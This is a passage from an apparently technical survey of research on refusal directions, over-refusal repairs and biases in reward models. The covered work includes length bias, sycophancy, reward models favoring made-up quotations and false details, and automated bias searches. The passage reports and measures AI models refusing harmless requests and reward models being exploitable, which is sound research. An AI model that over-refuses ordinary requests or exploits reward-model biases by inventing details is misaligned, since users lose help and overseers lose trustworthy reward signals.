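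Even so, strengthening any of the directions had much the same effect. In Gemma 2, refusals rose to at least 92% on prompts the model should refuse and at least 93% on harmless ones. These settings were so strong that differences would have been hard to see, but weaker settings showed the same trade-off. The style of refusal differed, with some directions leading to safety warnings and others to confusion or reminders that the model isn't human. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) found a similar pattern with two directions, one for missing knowledge and one for safety. Both generally increased refusals, but the models gave different reasons.

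To find out what the 11 directions have in common, Joad and colleagues used SAEs. For each category, they recorded which SAE features were active just before the reply and gave feature j the score

Δⱼ = (share of rightly refused prompts where j is active) − (share of answered harmless prompts where j is active).

A feature that is active on 90% of the refused prompts and 10% of the answered ones scores 0.8. The researchers compared the highest-scoring features from each category. A small group appeared across categories, including features for illicit content and disinformation. Many others appeared in only one or a few, such as features for legal disclaimers or short replies saying that the request makes no sense.

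Strengthening the top ten features of a category together increased refusals, while random features had much weaker effects. So the features influence the output, but the method can't show whether a feature represents harm or refusal. It leaves out harmless prompts that the model refused, which are needed to distinguish the two. The steering test doesn't distinguish them either, since Zhao and colleagues found that strengthening a harm direction also causes refusals.

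The feature labels are also uncertain. A language model labeled several of the shared features as about harm when given examples from one dataset, and as about the model's limitations when given examples from another.

### Constant pressure towards refusal

Some parts of a model push towards refusal whether or not the request is harmful. Each layer of a language model contains an attention component, which brings in information from other parts of the text, and an MLP, a small network that processes each position separately. In *Component and Dimension Sparsity in Transformer Refusal Mechanisms*, Siu, Grant-Richards and colleagues (2026) measured how closely the outputs of these components aligned with the refusal direction in four open models. The MLPs they examined generally pointed towards refusal about as much on harmless prompts as on harmful ones. Several attention components pointed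 towards refusal on harmful prompts, but on harmless prompts they aligned with it only slightly or pointed away from it.

A model like this could refuse a harmless request because attention fails to counteract the constant push toward refusal. The study didn't test this, since its harmless prompts were ordinary instructions that didn't sound dangerous. How much attention and MLPs each contribute may also depend on what is being compared. When Zhang and colleagues compared harm words with neutral words in Qwen3.5-4B, MLPs produced 73% of the shift along their direction, so the MLPs in that model do respond to wording.

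### Many correlated features, one with a known effect

Features that reliably accompany refusals may do little to cause them. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (Kazei, 2026) showed this for knowledge refusals, in which a model says it doesn't know something. The study did not test whether safety refusals work the same way.

Kazei put 784 factual questions to Qwen3-1.7B. The model refused 147 of them, all about events after its training data ended. It refused none of the obscure questions about earlier events, though it got two-thirds of them wrong. These refusals therefore also followed a proxy, signs that a question was recent, rather than a general lack of knowledge.

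A group of SAE features was more active before refusals than before wrong answers. These features represented styles of language, including official phrasing, polite wording, apologies and hedges about time. One represented the word "As," which began most refusals ("As of my knowledge cutoff..."). For all 30 wrong answers tested, strengthening that feature made the most likely next word one that opens a refusal. The apology feature was active in 97% of refusals, but strengthening it never made the model open with an apology.

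A feature for hedging about time distinguished refusals from wrong answers better than any other, including the "As" feature. As far as the tests show, an auditor who ranked features by correlation would have put the wrong one first. However, Kazei did not run the full causal test on the other features, so some may have effects the study missed. The "As" feature's effect was also narrow, since only about a third of the replies with a forced opening became refusals and the rest gave an answer.

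### Repairing false refusals

A repair for over-refusal should make the model refuse fewer harmless requests without making it answer more harmful ones. This is difficult if refusals of harmless and harmful requests depend on the same signal. Joad and colleagues found that suppressing a general safety direction nearly eliminated over-refusal, but refusals of harmful requests collapsed as well. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) notes that repairs rarely distinguish between the two kinds of refusal inside the model, and argues that no single direction captures over-refusal across tasks.

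*Surgical, Cheap, and Flexible* (2024) tries to separate false refusals from justified ones by ablating a vector specific to false refusals. Earlier vectors came from comparing harmful prompts with harmless ones, so they covered both kinds of refusal.

Zhang and colleagues tested a related change, moving Qwen3.5-4B's activations away from their harm-word direction. Xue and colleagues changed the training data instead. They paired refusals of harmful requests with helpful answers to 248 harmless versions of those requests. They trained a comparison model on the same refusals and about 22,000 general instructions from the Alpaca dataset.

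The table shows the results of both repairs on OR-Bench's hard harmless prompts. The harmful prompts come from OR-Bench in the first two rows and from Sorry-Bench, another benchmark, in the others. For the training repair, "before" means the model trained with Alpaca.

| Repair | Harmless prompts refused, before → after | Harmful prompts not refused, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Small shift away from harm words, Qwen3.5-4B | 88.6% → 85.7% | 1.4% → 2.0% |
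| Large shift away from harm words, Qwen3.5-4B | 88.6% → 67.1% | 1.4% → 5.5% |
| Matched training data, Llama 3, supervised training | 99.9% → 59.2% | 1.4% → 8.0% |
| Matched training data, Qwen2.5, supervised training | 99.6% → 51.6% | 0.5% → 4.9% |
| Matched training data, Llama 3, reinforcement learning | 98.5% → 57.1% | 8.2% → 25.3% |

The repair seems to have moved the refusal threshold and left the proxy in place. Refusals fell by 21.5 points on harmless prompts and only 4.1 points on harmful ones, but this doesn't show that the repair was selective. The model started out refusing almost every harmful prompt, and many of those refusals may have been far above the threshold. The odds of refusal (refusals divided by answers) allow a fairer comparison, and they fell by a factor of 3.8 on harmless prompts and 4.1 on harmful ones. That is roughly what would happen if the model had become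 less willing to refuse anything.

After training on the matched data, the odds of refusal in the supervised Llama 3 test fell by a factor of more than 400 on the hard harmless prompts, compared with about 6 on the harmful ones. The other two tests also showed a much larger drop on harmless prompts. A developer would expect this pattern if the new examples had weakened the link between refusal and the harmless parts of the requests.

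The baseline was weak, though. The Llama 3 model trained with Alpaca refused 96% of a set of school math problems, and the matched data reduced that rate to 1%. On Koala, a set of ordinary chat requests, refusals fell from 57% to 21%. That is a fivefold drop in the odds of refusal, similar to the drop for harmful prompts, so some of the improvement may come from a general shift in the refusal threshold.

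Much of the over-refusal also remained. Xue and colleagues write that their method brought refusals below the level before safety training, but in their results for supervised training, refusals were above that level on nearly every test. Llama 3 refused 17% of the hard harmless prompts before safety training and 59% after the repair. The researchers counted refusals by searching for phrases such as "Sorry, I cannot," so an unhelpful reply without such a phrase would count as an answer.

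The examples needed to be close to the harmful requests. When Xue and colleagues trained Llama 3 on the looser rewrites, it refused 55% to 60% of the Koala requests, about as many as with Alpaca. But it failed to refuse only about 4% of harmful requests, compared with 8% with the closer examples, so the closer examples made the model somewhat less safe.

Zhao and colleagues suggest using the model's separate harm signal to detect mistaken refusals. Their Latent Guard classifies a request by whether the model's activation at the end of the user's instruction is closer to its activations for harmful or harmless requests. It did about as well as Llama Guard 3 or better across several kinds of jailbreak, and was particularly good at identifying harmless requests that the chat model had refused. A developer would still have to get the chat model to answer the requests that Latent Guard classifies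 as harmless, and then check that it doesn't also answer more harmful ones.

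## Testing reward models with rewritten answers

When a chat model reacts too strongly to a word, it refuses a request. The same kind of fault in a reward model spreads to the policy trained on its scores. The first well-known example is that reward models gave longer answers higher scores. Researchers had noticed that chat models wrote longer answers after RLHF, but mostly attributed this to the reinforcement learning algorithm.

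### Length bias

In *A Long Way to Go* (2023), Singhal, Xu and colleagues traced the longer answers mainly to the reward models. They trained 7-billion-parameter models on three preference datasets: WebGPT (human judgments of answers to general questions), Stack (votes on answers to technical questions) and RLCD (machine-generated conversations and preferences). They then grouped answers of similar length and measured how much scores rose within each group during reinforcement learning. Any further rise in the average score came from longer answers.

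They also trained policies with a reward that ignored everything about an answer except its length:

reward = 1 − |length / L − 1|

L is a target length. The WebGPT target is 156 tokens, so a 78-token answer gets a reward of 0.5 whatever it contains. The win rates below measure how often simulated annotators, built on OpenAI models, preferred the trained policy's answers to those it gave before reinforcement learning.

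| Dataset | Average length before → after training (tokens) | Share of score gain not due to length | Win rate, learned reward | Win rate, length-only reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 100 → 230 | 2% | 58% | 56% |
| Stack | 203 → 257 | 53% | 58% | 59% |
| RLCD | 59 → 94 | 27% | 63% | 64% |

According to these annotators, which may themselves favor long answers, the learned reward models did no better than a formula that scores only length. But training with the formula must have changed more than the length of the answers. On WebGPT, the policy trained with it wrote answers averaging 118 tokens. Choosing the longest of eight answers from the original policy raised the average to 141 tokens, but the win rate was only 48%.

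The reward models also exaggerated a weak preference for longer answers in the data. Always choosing the longer answer would match only 56% of the WebGPT labels. Yet among answers to the same question, the correlation between length and the WebGPT reward model's score was 0.72. Singhal and colleagues found that the models' confidence stayed low on most training pairs. Their high-confidence predictions mostly favored the longer answer, including the predictions that were wrong.

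Balancing the data so that longer and shorter answers won equally often had mixed results. On WebGPT, it removed the correlation between length and reward but lowered the reward model's accuracy from 61.5% to 52.6%, close to guessing. On RLCD, the correlation barely changed. On Stack, accuracy also fell, from 70% to 62%, but the resulting policy wrote much shorter answers, and the simulated annotators preferred them to the standard policy's 57% of the time.

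None of this shows how much a reward model relies on length itself, because longer answers often contain more information. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) argues that some of the correlation between length and reward is legitimate for this reason. Fein and colleagues also found that several newer reward models penalize verbosity, so the direction of the bias can vary. An auditor has to edit the answers to measure how much a model relies on length.

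### Edits that reverse a preference

The contrastive explanations of Jiang and colleagues start from two answers that a reward model has already ranked. They use 15 fixed attributes, including correctness, harmlessness, politeness and verbosity, and make the edits in two steps:

1. GPT-4o identifies the words in an answer that are relevant to each attribute.
2. For one attribute at a time, it rewrites the answer around those words. It makes the preferred answer worse or the rejected answer better.

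The second step works against the model's original ranking, which makes reversals more likely. The preference flip rate for an attribute is the share of comparisons in which editing that attribute reverses the model's preference (a counterfactual) rather than leaving it unchanged (a semifactual).

Naming the attributes helped the method find reversing edits. On short answers, it found them for both answers in 69% of comparisons from one dataset and 80% from another. Two methods that edited answers without naming an attribute did so in at most 26%. Pointing the rewriter to particular words also kept the edits smaller. The later *RewardExplainer* (2026) also directs its rewriter to specific evidence in the answer.

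Jiang and colleagues could sanity-check their method because only one of their three main reward models had been trained on a dataset about harmlessness. When they made the preferred answers in that dataset worse, this model's preference reversed most often for edits to harmlessness and closely related attributes. Its ranking of the 15 attributes correlated only weakly with the other two models' rankings (rank correlations of 0.16 and 0.10), which were much closer to each other (0.68).

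The method could also show that two reward models made the same choice for different reasons. In one example, a user asked about the owner of a phone number, and both models ranked the answer that protected the owner's privacy higher. The model without harmlessness training changed its ranking after edits to politeness, relevance or assertiveness, while the model with that training changed its ranking only after edits to sensitivity or informativeness.

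Rude edits unexpectedly raised the score in some cases. Many answers in the harmlessness dataset deflect a question with something like "What do you mean?", and the rewriter often made these less polite by inserting "the hell." Jiang and colleagues collected 110 such pairs and tested five reward models on them. The three smaller models preferred the rude version 75%, 56% and 51% of the time, and two stronger models with 8 billion parameters preferred it 30% and 15% of the time. A rate near 50% suggests that a model has no average preference between the two versions, so only the model at 75% clearly favored the rude one. The test also covers only one phrase in one kind of reply.

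For most attributes, a high flip rate is not a fault, because Jiang and colleagues instructed GPT-4o to make the preferred answer worse, and a good reward model should often change its ranking in response. The rate also depends on how close the two original scores were. Jiang and colleagues did not try to repair any of the models, but they suggested labeling the edited answers and adding them to the training data.

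### What a rewrite changes by accident

An edit can also reverse a preference through a side effect, such as a corrected typo. Checking the rewrites doesn't fully solve this. *VoirDire* (2026), a method for correcting the biases of language models used as judges, assumes that even rewrites that pass its checks can alter an answer's quality or introduce other unintended changes.

Reber and colleagues deal with the side effects through the double rewrite introduced earlier. Let R(y) be the score of answer y, and let Re(y, 1) and Re(y, 0) be rewrites of y with and without some attribute. The estimated effect of the attribute on one answer is

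R(Re(Re(y, 0), 1)) − R(Re(y, 0)) if y has the attribute, and

R(Re(y, 1)) − R(Re(Re(y, 1), 0)) if it does not.

The overall estimate is the average over all answers.

Two of the answers in Reber and colleagues' paper show how much difference this makes. The attribute is length, and the scores come from ArmoRM, an open reward model.

| Answer | Original | Rewritten | Rewritten back | Effect of length, one rewrite | Effect of length, two rewrites |
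|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| On industrialization | 0.106 (short) | 0.128 (long) | 0.121 (short) | 0.022 | 0.007 |
| On the website Digg | 0.137 (long) | 0.113 (short) | 0.110 (long) | 0.024 | −0.003 |

With one rewrite, length appears to add about 0.023 on average, but with two it adds 0.002. The industrialization answer kept most of its higher score after the second rewrite made it short again, so most of the increase came from better writing. The averages over all eight length examples in the paper are similar, at 0.019 and 0.002.

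The Digg answer lost points when the rewriter shortened it and did not regain them when the rewriter lengthened it again. The new long version contains filler such as "it was quite a journey," which suggests that the rewriter did not restore the details it had cut. The double rewrite therefore seems to measure something close to the effect of padding.

Reber and colleagues found the same pattern on a larger scale. Across several leading reward models, they estimated a much larger effect of length when they compared the average scores of long and short answers than when they used the double rewrite. They suggest that length bias may be mainly an artifact of such comparisons. Singhal and colleagues' results are compatible with this if long answers usually score well because of what they contain. Even then, a policy trained on the scores will learn to write longer answers.

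The method also needs an attribute that makes sense for the text. When Reber and colleagues tested the effect of positive and negative sentiment, one answer was a neutral question about folding clothes. Two rewrites changed its phrase "always the same size" to "annoyingly the same size."

### Comparing reward models with people

Even a perfect estimate of an attribute's effect leaves open whether the effect is a mistake. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, addressed this by asking people to judge the same rewritten pairs as the models. They tested five features that are common in text written by language models:

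- **Length:** extra words that add little information.
- **Structure:** lists instead of ordinary paragraphs.
- **Jargon:** unnecessary technical terms.
- **Sycophancy:** excessive agreement with the user.
- **Vagueness:** many broad claims instead of a few specific ones.

For each feature, the researchers took 100 questions and used GPT-4o and the double rewrite to produce one answer with more of the feature and one with less. Three people judged each pair by majority vote. The researchers judged the vagueness pairs themselves because the questions were about language-processing research. They compared these judgments with the outputs of four open reward models, all trained on the Skywork collection of preference data.

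They used two measures. Let Δsᵢ be the score of the answer with the feature minus the score of the answer without it, for pair i. Let mᵢ be 1 if Δsᵢ is positive and 0 otherwise, and let hᵢ be 1 if most people preferred the answer with the feature and 0 otherwise. Then, for N pairs,

skew = (1/N) Σ mᵢ

miscalibration = (1/N) Σ |mᵢ − hᵢ|

Skew is how often the model chooses the answer with the feature, and miscalibration is how often the model and the human majority disagree. A model can have the same skew as the human majority and still have high miscalibration. If each chooses the flattering answer in five pairs out of ten, but never in the same pair, both have a skew of 50% and miscalibration is 100%.

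Sycophancy was a milder case of this. The reward models chose flattering answers about as often as people did, but disagreed with people on about 41% of the pairs. Miscalibration averaged 39.4% across the five features and was above 50% for jargon and vagueness.

The models chose the longer answer 60.1% of the time, while people chose it only 33.7% of the time. The models chose the answer with more jargon 47.5% of the time, compared with 20.9% for people. The models therefore showed no overall preference for jargon, but they erred by not penalizing it as people did.

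Bharadwaj and colleagues also measured how strongly the five features correlated with each set of choices. The average correlation was slightly negative for human choices (−0.12) and moderately positive for the reward models' choices (+0.36).

The training data may explain part of the difference. In a sample of 2,500 training pairs, annotators chose the answer with a list 65.5% of the time when only one of the two answers used a list, and the answer with jargon 54.4% of the time when only one used jargon. The researchers did not train new reward models without these imbalances, so they did not test whether the imbalances caused the models' preferences.

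### Why a preference for lists may not be a fault

The reward models preferred structure most strongly, choosing the list 89.5% of the time. But miscalibration was only about 15%, the lowest of the five biases, because people liked the lists about as much. An auditor who looked only at skew would call structure the worst of the five.

Low miscalibration doesn't show that the models can distinguish questions that suit a list from those that don't, though. If the models and the raters each picked the list 89.5% of the time, independently of each other, they would still disagree on only 19% of pairs. Most of the agreement could come from both nearly always choosing the list. To test whether a reward model scores paragraphs higher when they are better, an auditor would need more questions for which people prefer paragraphs.

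The human majority is also an uncertain standard. Bharadwaj and colleagues report an agreement rate that counts a unanimous vote as 1 and a two-to-one vote as 2/3. For length, the rate was 71.9%, which implies that only about 16% of the votes were unanimous, even after the researchers excluded ties and three-way splits. When a reward model's preference matches that of one rater but not the other two, it isn't clearly wrong.

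### Training on rewritten answers

Bharadwaj and colleagues then tried to repair the reward models with counterfactual data augmentation, which means adding edited examples to the training data. They looked for training pairs in which neither answer had a given feature, then used GPT-4o to add the feature to the rejected answer and left the preferred answer unchanged. For example, if both answers about exercise were in plain paragraphs, the new pair would contain the preferred answer in paragraphs and the rejected one as a list. They then trained each model further on 500 to 1,000 of these pairs per feature. For structure and jargon, they also included some ordinary examples.

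Average miscalibration fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and the average gap between the models' skew and people's fell from 20.5 to 10.0 percentage points. Scores on RewardBench, a general test of whether reward models choose the better answer, stayed about the same. The results for individual features, in percentage points, varied much more.

| Feature | Change in skew | Change in miscalibration | 95% interval for miscalibration |
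|---|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −29.8 | −22.7 | −36.0 to −9.4 |
| Jargon | −25.8 | −17.0 | −31.1 to −2.9 |
| Length | −15.2 | −3.4 | −17.8 to 11.0 |
| Sycophancy | −7.9 | +3.8 | −11.0 to 18.7 |
| Structure | −10.0 | +4.7 | −5.4 to 14.9 |

The improvement in the average came entirely from vagueness and jargon. Miscalibration for the other three features rose slightly on balance, but with only 100 human-rated pairs per feature, none of the three changes is distinguishable from zero.

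The repair probably gave poor results on structure and sycophancy because it only teaches the model to lower its score for a feature. In every new pair, the answer with the feature is the worse one. This helps when the model favors a feature more than people do. But before the repair, the models already chose lists about as often as people did, and flattering answers less often, so the new data pushed them further from human judgment.

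The researchers also combined the pairs for length, jargon and vagueness, the three features that had improved. One round of training on the mixture reduced the skew for jargon from 47.5% to about 23%, close to the human figure of 20.9%. The skew for length fell from 60.1% to 45.2%, still well above the human figure of 33.7%. The average RewardBench score dropped by about 0.9%.

It's unclear how well the repair would work on other text, because GPT-4o wrote both the training edits and the test pairs, following the same kind of instructions. A model could have learned to recognize GPT-4o's way of adding jargon without learning to judge jargon in general. RewardBench is a separate test, but it measures overall accuracy, not these five features.

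### Repairs that don't target named features

A developer can use this kind of augmentation only for features that someone has already identified. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) avoids the need for a list of these features by varying the quality of the answer instead. A language model names the properties that make an answer good, such as accuracy or relevance, and then writes better or worse versions that differ in one of them. The reward model trains on these pairs along with the original data.

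It also trains the reward model on ties, which are made by pairing two answers with an unrelated question. If both answers are about exercise and the new question is about taxes, neither is useful, so the reward model should score them equally however much they differ in length or formatting. This avoids the risk that rewriting an answer's style will also change its quality.

One version, based on a 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model, reached 87.8% accuracy on RewardBench, compared with 81.2% for ordinary training and 82.5% for RRM, an earlier augmentation method. It also beat the others on 21 of 23 kinds of altered text, such as paraphrases and answers with irrelevant code added, none of which it had trained on. This is better evidence of generalization than a test using the same rewrites as its training. However, the alterations reduced its accuracy by about 20%, compared with 22% for RRM,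 so much of its lead came from being more accurate in general.

Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *DynaCF*, use edited answers without adding any to the training data. Simple rules remove surface properties such as formatting, wordiness and stock phrases from the preferred answer in each training pair. The method then measures how much this changes the reward model's margin, which is the preferred answer's score minus the rejected one's. A large change suggests that the model is relying on style to get the pair right, so the pair counts for less in training:

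weight = max(0.1, 1 − s)

Here s is the average change in the margin, plus a penalty if the edits reverse the preference. If the edits change the margin by 0.4 without reversing the preference, the pair gets a weight of 0.6.

The repair raised the accuracy of a 4-billion-parameter model from 41.3% to 50.0% on the hardest part of RM-Bench, a test in which style is a poor guide to the better answer. The model had done worse than chance, which suggests that style was misleading it, and the repair only brought it up to chance. An 8-billion-parameter model improved from 49.8% to 54.4%.

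The weights have to be updated as the model learns. When Liu and colleagues calculated them only once, before training, the smaller model's overall accuracy on RM-Bench was 66.4%, compared with 69.0% with no repair and 73.1% with continual updates. According to them, a reward model has not yet learned its shortcuts at the start of training, so the early measurements reduce the weight of the wrong pairs.

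## Automated searches for unknown reward-model biases

Jiang and colleagues tested reward models for 15 attributes, and Bharadwaj and colleagues tested for five. In *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026) had language models propose the attributes instead. They found that a leading reward model often gives higher scores to answers with three spaces between words. Neither of the other two lists includes extra spacing, and few auditors would think to add it.

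### Proposing and testing biases in a loop

An automated search needs a definition of bias that a program can compute. For an attribute A, Wang and colleagues compare answers with and without it, and calculate

R(A) = average of [r(x, answer with A) − r(x, answer without A)]

J(A) = share of pairs in which a judge prefers the answer with A, counting ties as half.

The attribute is a bias if R(A) > 0 and J(A) < 0.5, meaning that the reward model likes it and the judge doesn't. The judge is Claude Sonnet 4.5, a language model standing in for people. The search has five steps:

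1. **Sample.** The researchers wrote 20 topics, such as workplace emails and conspiracy theories, and had language models generate user prompts for each. Six open models answer the prompts, and the reward model scores the answers.
2. **Propose.** A language model compares several answers to the same prompt and lists features that seem to go with high scores. The researchers don't tell it that they are looking for biases, because it might then repeat well-known ones. They also show it the scores in reverse, so that it looks for signs of a bad answer.
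3. **Test.** Another model adds each feature to existing answers, with instructions to change as little else as possible, and the program measures R and J.
4. **Select and vary.** The program keeps the features with the best combinations of high R and low J. A language model writes four variations of each, which go back to step 3.
5. **Validate.** After five rounds of testing, three rewriters from different companies repeat the edits on new prompts. The researchers drop features that fail statistical tests, then remove duplicates and anything they don't think people would dislike.

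The search runs separately for each topic because a reward model's preferences can depend on the topic. Adding a list raised the score from Skywork-V2-8B, the audited model, by only 0.02 points across a broad mix of prompts but by 2.30 points on how-to questions.

### Biases in Skywork-V2-8B

Skywork-V2-8B ranked first on RewardBench 2 at the time. The search produced 17 candidates from 7 of the 20 topics, and 10 of them met both criteria on a final test set. The table shows five of those 10 and, in the last row, one that did not qualify. The ranges cover the three rewriters.

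| Added feature | Topic | Change in score | Judge's preference for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three spaces between words | Political opinions | +1.00 to +1.27 | 2% |
| Unsourced quotation from a named official or agency | Made-up events | +1.10 to +1.29 | 8% to 18% |
| Claim to learn continuously from interactions | The model's consciousness | +0.57 to +0.95 | 11% to 12% |
| Advice to see a mental health professional if distressed | Conspiracy theories | +2.46 to +3.20 | 17% to 26% |
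| Common mistakes that get people caught | Unethical behavior | +0.12 to +1.87 | 21% to 57% |
| The closing phrase "Hope this helps!" | Python debugging | +0.88 to +0.96 | 50% |

The search reached triple spaces through a chain of variations. One of the sampled answers contained a typo, so the language model proposed spelling errors as a feature. Spelling errors lowered the reward model's score by 0.40, and the next variation, repeated words, lowered it by 0.76. But extra spacing raised the score by 0.91, and the search moved on to triple spaces.

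When Wang and colleagues tested triple spaces on all 20 topics, reward scores clearly rose in 11 and clearly fell in 7. The effect ranged from +2.37 for conspiracy theories to −3.68 for workplace emails. It was mostly positive for conversational prompts and negative for code, math and email, and the researchers don't know why.

The quotations were part of a broader problem. In one pair, the original answer said it couldn't provide information about specific newspaper articles, and the rewrite added a denial from an invented editor named Jane Doe. The researchers suspected that the model rewards made-up details in general, so they wrote and tested that attribute themselves. Subtly false details about a fictitious event raised the score by 2.52 points on average, although the judge preferred them only 16% of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a lead of 2.52 points corresponds to a predicted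 93% chance that a person would prefer the false answer.

This finding probably matters more than the spacing. A policy can only learn to exploit a bias if it sometimes produces the rewarded text. Wang and colleagues point out that some of their features may be too unusual for a policy to produce, but language models already invent details without encouragement. The researchers did not train a policy on these scores, so they haven't shown that such training would make it invent more.

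Some of the ten biases have weaker support than others. To pass the final test, a bias needed significant results for the score from two of the three rewriters and significant results for the judge from two, but not necessarily the same two. For the "getting caught" feature and one other, only GPT-5 mini's edits clearly met both criteria.

### Flat search and injected biases

To find out whether the repeated rounds helped, Wang and colleagues compared three ways of testing 320 features per topic: five rounds with four variations each, three rounds with eight, and a single flat round. They measured each search by adding up the score increases of the biases it found, discounting biases that resembled stronger ones. The five-round search did best and the flat search worst. However, they ran each version only once, and only six topics produced any biases, so part of the difference could be luck.

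They also tested what the search misses by injecting a known bias. They used a single reward model as both the target and the judge. If an answer had a chosen feature, they added a bonus to its target score and subtracted the same amount from its judge score. They also added random noise to both scores. The features were section headers, lists, and openings such as "Sure."

The language model often proposed the "Sure" opening even when the noise was much larger than the bonus. Its recall therefore looks good partly because its proposals don't depend strictly on the scores. The language model may suggest a familiar feature whether or not that feature affects the reward model's scores. Success also depended heavily on how common the feature was in the sampled answers. The search did best when a good share of the answers had the feature and a good share didn't, though each success rate comes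 from only ten trials.

The injection test covered only the proposal step. None of the sampled answers had triple spaces, so the search could have found that bias only through variations, which the test left out. An auditor therefore can't use the test to estimate how many equally strange biases the full search would miss. A more demanding test is to hide an objective in a whole language model and have auditors look for it without knowing what it is.

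### Training a model to explain scores

*RewardExplainer* (September 2026) uses the results of edits to train an explainer model. The explainer takes a prompt and two answers ranked by the reward model, and lists behaviors that may explain why one scored higher. Two edits test each explanation. ADD puts the behavior into the lower-scoring answer, which should raise its score, and REMOVE takes it out of the higher-scoring answer, which should lower its score.

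For a prompt about why cattle can fly, the proposed explanation was that the better answer responded directly before giving context. This explanation passed two tests. Adding "No—cattle cannot fly" to the start of the worse answer raised its score from 0.30 to 3.03, and moving the direct response to the end of the better answer lowered its score from 7.06 to 5.75.

The explainer first learned to imitate GPT-4o's explanations. It then generated several explanations for each of about 4,000 new pairs of answers, and the researchers ran both tests on each explanation. Further training made the explainer more likely to produce explanations like those that passed both tests and less likely to produce ones like the rest.

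The researchers evaluated the method on 300 new pairs, with three explanations for each. These are the results for FsfairX, an open reward model based on Llama 3:

| Source of the explanations | Passed ADD | Passed REMOVE | Passed both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive explanations (Jiang and colleagues' method) | 27.4% | 28.3% | 21.1% |
| GPT-4o | 45.6% | 43.5% | 35.6% |
| Explainer before test feedback | 45.0% | 42.5% | 32.3% |
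| Explainer after test feedback | 65.3% | 58.6% | 48.4% |

Feedback from the tests clearly helped, but about half of the explanations still failed at least one test. The standard is also low, because a change of any size in the right direction counts as a pass. If each edit were equally likely to raise or lower the score, a quarter of the explanations would pass both tests by chance. On the other two reward models, the best explainers passed both tests 45.3% and 41.4% of the time.

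### Six suspected biases and their repair

To find biases, the researchers took 50 pairs of answers and looked for cases where the reward model disagreed with the human label. From these, they kept the explanations that had passed both tests and had GPT-5.5 merge and filter them. For RM-Mistral-7B, this left six suspected biases:

- padding that repeats the same content at greater length
- more formal, polished or technical wording
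- restating the user's situation or feelings
- adding related topics that the user didn't ask about
- more definite or urgent wording
- precise statements of uncertainty, such as "80–90% confidence"

The search was less open-ended than it sounds, because at least three of the six biases were already suspected. The prompt for generating explanations lists unnecessary length, prestige language and confidence as possible shortcuts, and the training data includes Bharadwaj and colleagues' pairs, which target length, jargon and other features.

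As in Bharadwaj and colleagues' repair, GPT-4o added the suspected biases to rejected answers. It then checked that the preferred answers were still better. The researchers mixed the resulting 528 to 811 pairs per reward model with an equal number of ordinary pairs. For comparison, they trained another copy of each reward model on the same total number of pairs, all ordinary.

The table gives the percentage of correct choices on two tests of susceptibility to bias. One of them, RewardHackBench, comes from the developers of HARVE, a method that edits the reward head directly.

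| Reward model and test | Original | Ordinary data | Repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX, RewardHackBench | 70.2 | 74.8 | 77.8 |
| FsfairX, JudgeBiasBench | 62.6 | 65.1 | 70.4 |
| RM-Mistral, RewardHackBench | 70.2 | 76.2 | 78.7 |
| RM-Mistral, JudgeBiasBench | 69.0 | 70.1 | 74.5 |
| Skywork (1.7 billion parameters), RewardHackBench | 76.9 | 77.6 | 78.0 |
| Skywork (1.7 billion parameters), JudgeBiasBench | 75.8 | 76.4 | 76.6 |

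FsfairX improved by 7.6 points on RewardHackBench, but ordinary data alone accounted for 4.6 of those points. The targeted pairs added about 3 points for FsfairX, 2.5 for RM-Mistral and only 0.4 for Skywork. They made a bigger difference on JudgeBiasBench for FsfairX and RM-Mistral, but not for Skywork. Accuracy on JudgeBench, a general test, stayed within two points of the original for all three models.

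It's also unclear whether the repair worked by removing the biases it targeted. Most of the six biases concern style, yet in RewardHackBench's style category the repaired models did no better than those trained on ordinary data. FsfairX scored 78.8 with the repair and 79.8 with ordinary data. The repair's advantage for FsfairX and RM-Mistral came from other categories, including off-topic answers and flawed reasoning.

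### Scoring every one-word answer

An auditor can avoid relying on a language model's suggestions by testing every possible answer, if the answers are short enough. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) asked ten open reward models "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and scored every token in each model's vocabulary as the answer. A token is a word, part of a word or a symbol. Models built on Llama 3 had vocabularies of about 128,000 tokens, and those built on Gemma 2 had about 256,000. The researchers called the highest- and lowest-scoring answers optimal and pessimal tokens.

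Two models from the same developer gave very different results. The one built on Gemma scored "LOVE" highest, and the one built on Llama scored "freedom" highest. The lowest scores went mostly to slurs and words for violence in the Gemma model, and mostly to fragments of computer code in the Llama model. But "blacks" also scored near the bottom in the Gemma model, as did "homosexuals" in the Llama model. Christian and colleagues suspect the same cause as in the early toxicity filters, that the training data mention these groups disproportionately in rejected answers, but they did not test this.

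The models also tended to give common words higher scores. For "the best thing ever," all ten did, but the effect remained significant in only two after the researchers accounted for how positive each word is. For "the worst thing ever," it remained significant in eight. A reward model's preference for common words could make a policy's writing more generic.

The researchers compared the models with people using data from EloEverything, a website where visitors choose between pairs of topics from Wikipedia. The data covered about 7,500 topics and 1.8 million choices. The average rank correlation was 0.29 between a model and the visitors, and 0.55 between two models (measured by Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and around 0 for unrelated ones). "Black people" ranked about 203rd among visitors and 6,591st on average among the models. The visitors were not a representative sample,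 and they saw pictures and a differently worded question, but these differences seem unlikely to explain such a large gap.

Testing every possible longer answer would take too much computing power, so the researchers used an algorithm that repeatedly swaps tokens to raise or lower the score. For the Gemma model, adding formatting marks to a single word raised the score a lot. "LIFE" with the asterisks that Markdown uses for bold text scored 9.4, while the best single token scored 4.6.

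### Values inherited from the base model

The difference between "love" and "freedom" led to a second study, *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026), which traced the difference to the base models, the language models from which developers build reward models. The researchers took 263 words from psychology word lists for two kinds of value: agency, which covers individual goals ("success," "freedom"), and communion, which covers relationships ("family," "love"). They had the same ten reward models score these words as answers to 54 prompts.

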